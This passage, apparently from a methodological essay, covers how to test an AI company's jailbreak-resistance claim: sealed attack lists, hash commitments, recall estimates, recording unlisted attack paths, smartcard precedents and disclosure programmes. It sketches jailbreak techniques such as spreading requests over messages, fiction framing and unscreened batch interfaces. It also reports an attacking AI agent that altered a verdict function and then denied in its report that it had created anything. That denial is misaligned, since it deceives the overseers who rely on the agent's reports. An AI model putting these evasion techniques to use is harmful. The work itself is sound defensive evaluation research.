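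One possible reply is to study narrower problems with formal definitions, as Rando and colleagues themselves recommend for scientific work. The company's claim is already partly defined, because it fixes the requests, the threshold of 75 useful answers and the limits on the attacker. "Useful" remains vague, but experts could write down in advance what a useful answer to each request must contain. They would have to know the subject well, since even people have trouble judging whether instructions for a weapon would work.

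A harder case is an attacker who splits a forbidden request into harmless questions and combines the answers. Rando and colleagues give such attacks as a reason it is hard to show that a model will never give out certain information. The company has to decide whether combined answers count towards the 75. If combined answers don't count, its testers can leave these attacks off the list, but an attacker might still learn everything needed. If they do count, the list has to include paths on which no single message looks objectionable. Two teams that decided this differently could write the same list and disagree about whether it was complete.

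A narrow claim is easier to test, but it isn't necessarily true or sufficient for safety. Image classifiers that withstand small changes to pixels may fail against other attacks, and defending against even those small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. Rando and colleagues also wrote that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts, because automated search worked poorly on text. FAR.AI's toolkit has since found universal jailbreaks automatically, but it did so by recombining techniques its developers had given it. This is better evidence that automated search can find effective combinations of known techniques than that it can find new kinds of attack.

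### How people judge an incomplete list

Even with a precise claim, somebody has to judge whether the list leaves out anything important. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment, also described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), in which college students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start. One group saw the full tree, with six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. A second group's tree lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and a third group's lacked those for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. The instructions warned every group that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

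Students who saw the full tree attributed about 8 in 100 failures to "all other problems". Students who saw the tree without three of its branches should have attributed about 47 in 100 to that category to account for what was missing, but their estimate was only about twice the first group's. They attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the three causes they could still see. Professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

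In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people don't adjust fully for missing branches. They found that the main one was availability, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Ambiguous categories made the problem worse. Expertise may help more than the mechanics' results suggest. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully.

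The invented company could easily run into the same bias. If its testers show a professional jailbreaker their two paths and ask how likely some other path is to work, the answer will probably be too low. It would be better if the jailbreaker wrote a separate list before seeing theirs. The experiment differs from this situation in an important way, though, because the students had to divide up 100 failures, while someone reviewing a list of attacks would be looking for gaps and might find more of them. The researchers also compared the students' estimates with those of the group that saw the full tree, not with records of real breakdowns, so the study measured consistency more directly than accuracy.

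### How many known threats people find

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well students list threats using STRIDE. The technique is named after six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, then works through checklists of the threats that could affect each part.

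The study involved 57 master's students in computer science over three years. They worked in teams, using a printed catalogue of threats to analyze an online publishing system for newspapers. They began in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts independently marked the results in the first two years, and only one did in the third. The experts calculated each team's precision, the share of its reported threats that were correct, and its recall, the share of the applicable threats in the catalogue that it reported.

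| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
| Security controls in the system | None | Authentication and authorization |
| Average time per team | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Most of what the students wrote was correct, but they overlooked about two thirds of the threats. In the first two years, the average team found 21 threats and missed 39, although every missed threat was in the catalogue they had in front of them. Teams varied widely, and one found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Scandariato and colleagues noted that the students did not seem to realize how much they had missed, which fits the fault-tree results.

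The researchers looked for threats that the student teams consistently missed in the two worst categories and found none. They thought the sheer number of threats had overwhelmed the students. The teams only had to give one example of each kind of threat. If they had applied every relevant threat to every part of their diagrams, the average list would have had 214 entries, and the largest diagram would have taken one person up to 26 working days. Such a list would cover the whole diagram, but only for threats in the catalogue.

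Since the omissions seemed to follow no pattern, merging several teams' lists should help. If each team independently had a 36% chance of finding any given threat, the chance that all five teams would miss it is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. Real teams with the same training would probably find more of the same threats, and so miss more together. Merging would also not help with threats missing from the catalogue.

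The figure of 0.36 is not a good estimate of how complete the company's own list is, because its testers might be professionals and its safeguards have little in common with a newspaper website. But the students had an easier task in one respect, because they had a catalogue to check their work against. More generally, precision and recall can differ widely, so a reviewer who finds every entry on the company's list sound has learned almost nothing about what is missing.

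The same distinction matters when a language model writes the list. Liang and colleagues' review of their model's verdicts tested precision, not recall. Measuring recall would require a reference list that the model had not seen. A model trained on the STRIDE catalogue could reproduce it in full and so avoid the students' omissions, but this would be no evidence that it could find unfamiliar threats.

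The company's testers could get a more informative figure by collecting attack paths that researchers first published after the model's training data ends. They would give the model a description of the safeguards but no internet access, then count how many of these paths it lists. If it listed 10 out of 40, its recall for recently published paths would be 25%. The testers should also count its incorrect entries, since a model that lists thousands of vague possibilities could achieve high recall but leave them with more attacks than they have time to try.

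## Fixing the list before testing begins

An incomplete list is still useful if readers can be sure the testers wrote it before seeing any results. Once the invented company's testers have worked through the list for a few weeks, they know which entries succeed, which are tedious to try, and how the final report will look. They could then drop awkward entries, add easy ones, or decide that a successful attack doesn't count. They could do this without being dishonest, because each change can seem reasonable at the time.

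Preregistration deals with the same problem in other fields. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for software vulnerabilities, explains that preregistration separates tests of a prediction from findings made while exploring the data, and that it prevents selective reporting. Experiments on language models especially need this protection because researchers can vary a prompt in endless ways.

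### What to fix besides the list

Testers who fix only the list can still change the result in other ways. The invented company's plan should settle six more matters before the first attempt:

| Matter | What the plan says | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, classifiers and account check as they stood on 1 October | Patching the safeguards between attempts |
| Effort per entry | 40 hours or $1,000, whichever runs out first, unless the entry succeeds sooner | Giving up early on a promising entry |
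| Stopping rule | Try every entry, even after one succeeds | Ending the test after a run of failures |
| Success criterion | Useful answers to more than 75 of the 100 fixed requests | Raising the threshold to 80 after an attack gets 78 |
| Judge | Two biologists with a written answer key, who don't know which entry produced an answer | Replacing the judges after a close result |
| Rule for new finds | An entry covers an attack only if it gives the same mechanism for every safeguard | Stretching an old entry to cover an attack the testers missed |

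The effort rule sets a minimum as well as a maximum for the time testers spend on an entry. If the plan set only a maximum, such as 40 hours, a tester could try an entry for ten minutes and mark it as failed.

The version of the system being tested can be hard to keep fixed. *Trusting the Tool* warns that companies can change a hosted model without changing the interface researchers use to access it. The testers' own software may also change. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Fly That Stopped*, reports that a program updated itself during an experiment on automated penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. The resulting failures triggered a preset stopping rule, and Moutesidis discarded the affected runs and turned off the updates before resuming. If the invented company relies on frequent patches as one of its safeguards, the plan could hold the patching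 procedure constant instead of the version, and the testers would log every change.

The choice of success criterion can greatly change the measured success rate of attacks. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, studied attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while working for a user. One measure counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, such as a database query tool. By this measure, 21.7% of 258 recorded attacks succeeded. But users' legitimate tasks often required the same tool. When Shaw counted only the runs in which the agent also used the tool for the attacker's purpose, the figure fell to 1.2%. Shaw had good reasons for preferring the second measure, but anyone who had already seen both figures could have justified either.

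Adding entries that are bound to fail can distort the result, depending on how the testers report it. If 2 of 40 entries succeed, the success rate is 5%, and adding 60 entries that are bound to fail lowers it to 2%. One success refutes the company's universal claim, whatever the rate. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) tests whether an attacker can reconstruct private text from the messages that pass between two parts of a divided language model. Its score for a defence similarly depends on the most successful attack, so adding another attack can make the defence look worse but never better. Even so, a reader might take "all 100 paths failed" as a sign of thoroughness when 60 of them could not have succeeded.

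### Problems that sealing doesn't solve

Sealing a list before testing also preserves any mistakes in it. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026), a preregistered study of an AI agent that looks for security flaws, scored the agent against a fixed list of 20 entries. One login flaw matched two entries, so it was counted twice in all 20 runs.

Sealing also can't ensure that testers carry out the attacks. In the benchmark Shaw examined, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. The test program inserted the hidden instructions only if a description in the test file matched one of four expected phrases. Otherwise it ran the test without them, gave no warning, and counted the result as an attack attempt. If someone had sealed this benchmark in advance, every check on the seal would have passed. Shaw's replacement program won't start unless it can place each instruction somewhere the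 agent must look to do its task.

Weak attempts are harder to detect than missing ones, because a tester might spend the full 40 hours on an entry but do the work badly. Politis and Pappas partly address this by requiring a comparison without the defence. If an attack recovers little text even from an undefended system, its failure against the defended one doesn't count as a pass, and their software reports insufficient evidence. The invented company's testers could likewise try each entry on a version of the model with its classifiers switched off. If an entry fails there too, the idea may be bad or the tester may have carried it out badly. In either case, its failure against the full system is little evidence that the classifiers work.

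### Three ways to seal a list

The simplest way to fix the list before testing is to register it with a service that records the date. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used AsPredicted, a website that stores dated study plans and can keep them private until the researchers release them. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the desired result appears. The paper's registered plan fixed the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for excluding answers, and the thresholds for deciding whether p-hacking had occurred.

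Some researchers rely on Git, a program that keeps a dated history of changes to files. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) treats the Git date on its hypotheses as immutable. But Git takes that date from the user's computer, and the user can change it. The date is more convincing if an outside service also recorded when it received the file.

The testers could instead deposit the list with a third party, such as a government institute or a law firm, which would confirm afterwards that nobody had changed it. This suits lists that are too dangerous to publish. An expert third party could also check that the entries are serious. However, readers have to trust the third party, which may be difficult if the company is paying it.

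A cryptographic commitment requires less trust. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The invented company's testers would proceed as follows:

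1. Write the list and the rest of the plan in a file, L.
2. Generate a random string, r, of 64 characters.
3. Join r to the beginning of L, compute the hash of the result, and publish it: h = SHA-256(r followed by L).
4. Carry out the test.
5. Publish r and L, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with h.

If the testers drop an entry after step 3, the hash of the shorter file will not match h. The plan must also state the length of r. Otherwise the testers could later claim that the first entry was part of r, which would remove that entry from the list without changing the hash.

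The random string r stops people from guessing the list. Suppose the testers publish the hash of the list alone, and the list consists of names copied, in order, from a public catalogue of 40 techniques. Each technique is either on the list or not, so there are 2^40 possible lists, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could try them all in about 18 minutes, and the one that matched would be the testers' list. If r has 64 characters, each one of 16 possible symbols, there are 2^256 possible strings. The company would have to guess both the string and the list, which is computationally infeasible.

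If the testers want to reveal some entries and keep others secret, they can publish a separate hash for each entry. Each entry then needs its own random string. Without one, the company could hash all 40 names in the catalogue and identify the entries almost instantly.

A commitment shows that the list existed when the hash was published, but not that testing hadn't started. Testers could try the attacks in secret, write a list that suits the results, and then publish its hash. In the p-hacking study, the researchers avoided this problem by registering their plan on 25 March 2026, before the models they would test existed. They couldn't name those models, so they set rules for which future models would qualify, and six later did. The invented company's testers could likewise publish their list's hash before the company finishes the version they will test. They would have to build the list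 from an earlier version or from design documents, and might miss attack paths that exist only in the finished system.

Testers could also publish hashes of ten different lists and later reveal only the list that makes the company look best. To prevent this, they should name the test when they publish the hash, and publish it where readers would notice other hashes for the same test.

### Sealing in recent studies

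Several studies from September and October 2026 use parts of this procedure. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the closest equivalent to a sealed list of attack paths. The researchers built a program that monitors a language model's internal activity for signs of an attack, and tested it on 40 published attack methods, five in each of eight categories. They counted all prompt templates from the same method as one entry, much as a path on the company's list covers all its variants.

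The protocol requires the researchers to freeze the list, a log of alternates, the exact model versions, the tasks, the judges' instructions, the statistical plan, and the attack budget and stopping rule for each method. An alternate can replace an entry only for a documented scientific or technical reason, and only if it belongs to the same category. If an entry won't run on one model, the researchers keep it on the list and note the problem. Nobody may use the final test results to revise any of this. If a correction is unavoidable, it goes into a new version of the protocol and invalidates the final runs it affects.

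The last rule strongly discourages convenient corrections, but it could also discourage necessary ones, because repeating 60 of the company's entries might take 2,400 hours. If the testers save every answer, as Politis and Pappas do with their attackers' guesses, they can correct a mistake in the answer key by judging the answers again instead of repeating the tests. They could publish both scores to show readers what the correction changed.

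Politis and Pappas also make omissions visible. Their report marks each applicable threat as covered, partial, unmeasured or out of scope, and they do not count a program crash as a failed attack. When they change the set of attacks or the scoring, they assign a new version number and keep the earlier results. For the invented company, an entry the testers never reached would stay in the final table as "unmeasured".

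Their software can also keep a hash-chained journal, in which each record includes the hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting a record changes every later hash. This would be useful for logging attempts during the company's test, but Politis and Pappas point out that whoever controls an unsigned chain can recalculate all of it. An outsider therefore needs to keep a copy of some of the hashes. Shaw's program stores the hash of the test suite with the results of each run. This identifies the suite that produced the results, but only a hash published beforehand would show that the suite existed before the run.

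Researchers can publish a strict protocol without following it. Guo and colleagues set out rules for seven kinds of evaluation, including one against attackers who know about the monitoring program, but they describe these rules as a contract, not as completed work. Their reported results don't include such attackers. They did check some of their rules, and found no overlap between training and test data in any of 310 divisions of the data. In the compression study, researchers wrote a program to stop themselves from publishing a paper unless its hypotheses were older than its final results. They later reported that the program was not connected to anything and that they had found no evidence it ever had been.

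Moutesidis' study shows how much readers can learn when a researcher discloses where the work departed from the plan. It compared two ways for a security scanner to choose its next action, and measured how often each repeated earlier actions. The plan called for ten targets. Two made the test program hang, and according to the project's records, Moutesidis dropped them before looking at the results. On the remaining eight, the new method repeated itself less on six and tied on two. If neither method were better, the chance of the new one winning all six untied comparisons would be 1 in 64. But the analysis program, which Moutesidis had fixed in advance, was written for ten targets and returned the verdict "incomplete_pairs".

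Moutesidis published that verdict alongside the argument for accepting eight targets, so readers who disagree with the argument can still see that the plan changed. They can also see that the reviewer who approved the change was a separate AI-assisted session under Moutesidis' direction, not an independent person. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* also reports six departures from its plan. One came partway through the study, and the researchers checked that their main result pointed in the same direction before and after it.

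### Who may see the list

If the company sees the list before the test, it can train its classifiers on the listed attacks. This may make the model safer, since it fixes real weaknesses. But when those attacks then fail, readers can't tell whether the classifiers would also stop attacks the company hadn't seen. The testers can find out by withholding some entries from the company.

Guo and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on their monitoring program. They trained it on 39 of the 40 attack methods, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each method. On average, it detected 81.1% of the attacks it had not trained on and raised false alarms on 0.70% of harmless inputs. When they withheld all five methods in a category, it still detected 78.1%. The program had evidently learned something more general than the features of particular methods.

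Other detectors in the study show why testers should look at each withheld entry separately. One that examined only the input text detected 92.7% of the withheld attacks on average, more than the monitoring program did, but it detected none of the attacks that used one particular method. If its developers had been able to train on that method, the weakness might never have appeared in the test, and an attacker who found a comparable gap could use it every time.

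The withheld methods were new to the detectors, but nobody had designed them to evade detection, so we can infer little from these figures about an attacker who studies the monitoring program and tries to avoid setting it off. The figures also measure how often the program noticed an attack, not how often the attack failed. Guo and colleagues found that the model's internal activity was hardly better than chance at predicting whether an attack would succeed.

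The invented company's testers have a list of 125 paths, with five techniques for each of the three filters. They should draw one technique per filter by lot and withhold every path that uses any of the three. The company then sees 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths, and 61 remain secret. Choosing the 64 paths at random would almost certainly reveal all 15 techniques, and the company could prepare for every one of them. If attacks succeed much more often on the secret paths, the company has probably tuned its safeguards to the paths it saw.

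The withheld entries stay secret only until the testers use them, because the company hosts the model and can see each attack as it arrives. This is another reason to fix the system version for the whole test. Guo and colleagues recommend testing a detector on each new attack method before anyone trains it on that method, since this can be done only once. The withheld entries are no longer new to the company after the test, so a company that wants to repeat the test every year will need unfamiliar entries each time.

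Publishing a list of working attacks would help attackers. Guo and colleagues release the names of their methods, checksums and summary results, but restrict access to the harmful requests and modified models. If each entry had its own hash, the invented company's testers could publish the attacks that failed and show the successful ones only to the company and a government institute.

### Adding an open stage

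A red team that has to follow a sealed plan can't change course during testing. If a model refuses a request with unusual hesitation, the team has to finish its current entry on the list before following up, while a real attacker could follow up immediately. Adaptive attacks often defeat defences that did well against fixed ones.

The testers can meet this objection by dividing the test into two stages. In the first, they follow the sealed plan exactly and note any leads without pursuing them. In the second, they may try anything within the attacker limits, including attacks based on what they have learned. They report the two stages separately. If all 125 entries fail in the first stage and the testers then find a universal jailbreak after 12 hours of work in the second, the company's claim is false. But they must not report that "1 of 126 paths succeeded", which would imply that the successful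 path was on the list.

Guo and colleagues' rules for adaptive attacks would suit the second stage. The developers may not update the monitoring program after seeing the attacks. If they retrain it, they must test it on fresh data and report the outcome as a separate development result. Without these rules, a company could patch each weakness as the testers found it and report only that the final version had resisted every attack.

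Trying all 125 entries is expensive, and a company that runs short of money will be tempted to cut the open stage that follows. The plan should reserve a budget for that stage. If the company only wants to find a jailbreak quickly, it may do better to begin with the open stage.

Testers with a sealed plan can still adapt between rounds. In an earlier round of Moutesidis' study, seven of nine targets produced ties. The plan required at least five targets without a tie, so Moutesidis drew no conclusion, worked out which kind of target could show a difference, and chose new targets of that kind for the next round. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that red teamers first explore freely, then turn some of their successful attacks into fixed tests that they can repeat on later versions. The invented company's testers could turn their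 open-stage finds into fixed tests too and add them to the next sealed list. By then the company will probably have defended against those attacks, so the tests will be better for checking that its repairs still work than for finding new weaknesses.

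## Recording attack paths that were not on the list

In the open stage of a test, testers will probably find attacks they hadn't planned, and someone has to decide whether the sealed list already covered them. The invented company would like a successful attack to fall outside its claim, while the testers would rather treat it as a version of something they had listed. The plan already has a rule for new finds, but applying it takes care.

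### Variant, unlisted path or outside the scope

The testers first check that the find is within the claim's scope, then apply the plan's rule:

1. Do the steps need anything that the claim rules out, or lead to a different outcome? An attack that needs an employee's help or $5,000 worth of computing is outside the scope. So is one that steals other customers' messages.
2. Does an entry on the sealed list give the same mechanism for every safeguard? If so, the attack is a variant of that entry. If not, it is an unlisted path.

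Neither answer depends on whether the attack worked. The person who decides should therefore see a description of the steps but not the result.

Two borderline cases show how the rule works. In the first, the list includes the entry "send the requests through an interface that neither classifier covers". During the sealed stage, the testers try image uploads, find that both classifiers screen them, and mark the entry as failed. In the open stage, a tester finds that neither classifier screens the company's batch service, which answers thousands of requests overnight. This path is a variant of the listed entry, even though nobody had thought of the batch service, because the entry covers any unscreened interface and the rest of the attack is the same. The testers therefore need to correct their earlier result, since the entry they marked as failed works. If the entry had mentioned only image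 uploads, the batch service would be an unlisted path.

In the second case, a tester spreads each forbidden request over several messages, which the input classifier reads one at a time. This path is unlisted, since the nearest entry puts the whole request in one message. The attack works, but the tester needed 37 hours to find it, and two account bans would have added 8 more. The company argues that a 45-hour attack falls outside a 40-hour claim. However, a listed path that hasn't worked after 40 hours stays on the list as a failure, and the same should apply here. The tester can now repeat the steps in two hours, so the attack itself doesn't require 45.

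The tester therefore found an unlisted path that did not succeed within the limits. The claim still holds, but a slightly faster outsider would refute it. If the tester published the method, the next outsider could use it in two hours, which would make the claim false.

### What to write down

A record of the second case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | U3, found on the system version of 1 October |
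| Date | 3 November |
| Finder | Tester B, a professional jailbreaker |
| Stage of testing | Open |
| Steps by kind | Open an account under a plausible identity, spread the request over several messages, present it as fiction, disguise the answer |
| Effort spent | 37 hours and $600, plus 8 hours for bans; 2 hours to repeat |
| Result | Useful answers to 81 of the 100 requests |
| Nearest listed entry | Entry 9, which puts the request in one message |
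| Reason missed | The testers assumed that the input classifier reads whole conversations |
| Effect on the claim | Not refuted, because the attack took more than 40 hours |
| Effect on the list | Incomplete |
| Fix and retest | Classifier reads whole conversations from 20 November; attack failed on 24 November |

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends a similar form for flaws in AI systems. The form covers the system, the time, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, and the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, the paper also recommends statistics on how often they appear, because a single bad answer may be due to chance. The company's record includes such a figure, 81 answers out of 100. The record describes only the kinds of steps used in the attack, so the instructions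 for reproducing it belong in a restricted file.

The fields that most improve the next list are the nearest listed entry and the reason the testers missed the path, neither of which is needed in an ordinary flaw report. If the testers wrongly believed that the classifier reads whole conversations, they can look for other paths that exploit the same mistake, much as Weissman's teams generalized from confirmed flaws. If they had never heard of the technique, they need to read more or recruit someone else. If they thought of the path but dismissed it as hopeless, they should be slower to delete entries.

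### Two separate consequences

The record has one field for the claim and another for the list because a find can affect either without the other:

| | Works within the limits | Fails within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted path | The claim is false and the list is incomplete | The claim survives and the list is incomplete |
| Variant of a listed path | The claim is false, but the list had the path | Neither changes |

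Testers can easily forget an unlisted path that fails, since it leaves the security claim intact. It still matters, because they missed an attack that someone could have tried and may have missed a more effective one. But anyone can invent hopeless attacks, and a long record of them would make a good list look bad. Testers should therefore record a failed path only if they would have listed it had they thought of it. They should also report failures separately from successes, because there is less room to dispute whether a successful path belonged on the list.

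Successful paths also allow a rough estimate of the list's recall. Suppose the testers sealed a list of 24 paths, and 2 of them succeed. In the open stage they find 3 more successful attacks, but one is a variant of a listed path that had already succeeded. That leaves 2 + 2 = 4 distinct successful paths, 2 of which were on the list, so its estimated recall on successful paths is 2/4, or one half. The success rate of the listed attacks, 2 in 24, is a separate measure.

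With so few successes, a single decision under the novelty rule can change the recall estimate substantially. If the testers had counted the variant as an unlisted path, recall would be 2/5, or 40%. If they had interpreted a listed entry broadly enough to cover one of the unlisted paths, it would be 2/3, or 67%.

Recall also depends on attacks that nobody has carried out. Let u be the number of working paths that are not on the list and have not been found, and k the number of the 22 failed entries that would have worked if the testers had tried them more skilfully. The true recall is then (2 + k) / (4 + k + u). If four more paths remain unfound and none of the failed entries would have worked, it is 2/8, or 25%. If two of the failed entries would have worked and nothing else remains unfound, it is 4/6, or 67%. The testers made this second kind of error with the batch service, where the list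 had the path but they missed the variant that worked.

A short open stage makes recall look high. If the testers had spent one afternoon on it and found nothing, they would have calculated a recall of 2/2, or 100%. They need to report how long they searched and who searched, because people who wrote the list will tend to overlook the same paths again. A second team helps, and the overlap between the paths each team finds can give a rough idea of how many remain undiscovered.

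The recall figure is mainly useful for judging the next list. If the same testers write a new list for the repaired system and every listed attack fails, readers will know that the testers' previous list missed at least half of the successful paths known at the time.

### Retesting after a repair

The last field of the record, on the fix and retest, is easy to fill in too optimistically. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, provides unusually detailed evidence from a different kind of system. In this system, AI agents write programs that check the answers of automated solvers, and no human reviews the code. Since an agent might cheat to get its work accepted, the system includes automatic checks on the agents. Philipp tested these with a fixed catalogue of seeded defects, meaning flaws that someone puts in deliberately to see whether the checks catch them:

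| Kind of attack | Defects seeded | Accepted before fixes | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Edit to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Program altered to print a false verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistranslation of the program for the solver | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |

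The checks accepted 14 of the 61 defects at first and none after the fixes. The programs that check proofs withstood every attack, and all the weaknesses were in the tools and procedures that control the agents. For example, the system stopped an agent from changing a protected specification with an editing tool but not with an ordinary shell command. Philipp also included a backdoor that the specification itself would permit and only a human reviewer could catch, but marked it as not built.

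Philipp points out that the fixes were written for the same catalogue of attacks used in the retest, so the zeros in the last column don't show whether the fixes would stop the next variant. For example, the first of the three false-verdict attacks came from an AI agent that Philipp had set to attack the system. Philipp responded by locking the contents of each function that prints a verdict, so that any change would trigger an alarm. An outside reviewer then devised two variants that got past this fix, one by altering a helper function that the locked code relied on. After Philipp locked the whole files, all three attacks failed.

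If Philipp had rerun only the first attack after the first fix, that row would have read "1 before, 0 after" while two similar attacks still worked. The same caution applies to the new classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report, because the figure of over 99% was for the technique that prompted the repair. The invented company's testers should therefore repeat U3 exactly, then have someone who didn't design the repair look for variants that get past it. They should also rerun the sealed entries, because a classifier that reads whole conversations may perform worse on single messages.

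The behavior of Philipp's attacking agent is also a reason to check the "finder" and "steps" fields against independent evidence. The agent altered the function that prints the verdict, but claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. If the company's testers use AI agents, they should take the steps from the system's logs, not from the agent's own account.

### The precedent of smartcards

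Smartcard certification has long combined shared lists of attacks with a search for new ones. Certifiers test the chips in bank cards and passports against attackers who may have a laboratory. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), a guide to applying an international security evaluation standard, has a version history going back to July 2002. An expert group called JHAS contributes to the current European version. The group brings together certification bodies, test laboratories, developers and end users, according to *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* by Eurosmart, the industry association that runs the group.

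The detailed catalogue of attack methods is confidential, and its maintainers revise it as attacks develop. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, is public but describes the attacks only in general terms. They include disturbing a chip so that it makes errors and working out secret keys from its power consumption. Most of the guide is about measuring the effort an attack takes. Evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, access to the product and equipment it requires. A higher total means a harder attack, so a card can pass even if evaluators can break it, as long as doing so takes more effort than the certificate requires the card to withstand.

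The guide scores the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, then adds the two scores. On its time scale, the 45 hours the company's tester spent on U3 would earn 2 points, and the two hours needed to repeat it would earn 3. Repetition earns more points for the same time because the guide assumes the discoverer shares complete instructions with other attackers. The company's 40-hour limit was awkward to apply because its claim doesn't distinguish discovery from repetition.

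Smartcard evaluators also rescore new kinds of attack that can be reused on other products. At first, the score includes the time and expertise needed to develop the attack. The certification body then chooses a date, harmonized across the European scheme, after which evaluators award no points for that development. The attack then counts as easier, which can only make it harder for later cards to pass. AI testers could similarly stop counting the effort of finding an unlisted path once the technique is widely known.

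ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) requires evaluators at test laboratories to do more than know the list. They must adapt and combine known attacks for each chip, and be able in principle to develop new ones. Even a thorough evaluation goes out of date. Eurosmart complained in *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) that certificates showed only that a product met the requirements on the day of certification. According to Eurosmart's *comments on Draft EUCC Implementing Act* (2025), the newer EU scheme allows a laboratory to reassess a certified product when the threats to it change.

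Because the smartcard catalogue is confidential, buyers have to trust that it is good. Some certifiers publish their catalogues, as GlobalPlatform did with *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), which covers chips in connected devices. The case for secrecy is strong for smartcards because an issuer may have to replace millions of cards to repair a hardware flaw. The company can change its hosted model in days, so it has less reason to keep an old attack secret. But anyone with an account could try a published jailbreak without a laboratory, and it might also work on other companies' models.

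### Reports from outsiders after release

After release, most people looking for unlisted paths will have no connection to the test, so the company needs a way for them to report what they find. Software developers have decades of experience with such arrangements. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and published in September 2025, considered how well that experience carries over to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies broadly welcomed public programmes for reporting bypasses. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers.

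They also warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge the severity of a bypass and how to handle one that works on several companies' models. *Mind the Gap* (2024) was more pessimistic and argued that attempts to adapt existing processes to AI security were "doomed to fail", partly because it can be unclear who owns a vulnerability. Ordinary software flaws usually have an obvious owner. On 18 November 2026, Philipp reported flaws in five programs to their maintainers and included a minimal example that reproduced each flaw. Three days later, one program's maintainers had fixed both of its flaws, and another's had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix. One report had received no answer.

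Many AI companies offer outsiders much less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% provided no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, so a company that accepts reports of stolen passwords may still have no channel for reporting a jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found the same inconsistency among the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, but participants had to sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission, even after a fix. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 required no such agreement and allowed finders to tell other affected companies. Google DeepMind, Meta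 and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

Google argued that repairs need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and the unanswered email is a single case. But their complaint about missing channels is hard to dismiss given the survey by Piao and colleagues.

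Their other main complaint was that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade them low. Gleave said that developers disputed severity even with FAR.AI. The invented company could avoid part of this dispute because it fixed its requests and its threshold in advance. If an outsider's technique gets useful answers to 78 of the 100 requests within the limits, it refutes the claim, however serious the company considers the technique. This works only if the company has outside reports judged by the same two biologists who judged the test.

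The company would also need to try each reported technique on a saved copy of the version it tested, because an attack that works only on a later version doesn't refute the claim about the earlier one. It does refute any claim that the company has extended to the later version. If people who find attacks have nowhere to report them, or can't speak about what they reported, successful paths will be missing from the record, and the list's recall will look higher than it is.

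Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company, and allow publication after a limited period. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an early version of part of such a clearinghouse. FLARE-AI sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988, but AI developers are free to ignore it.

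## What failed attacks show, from a list and from a sample

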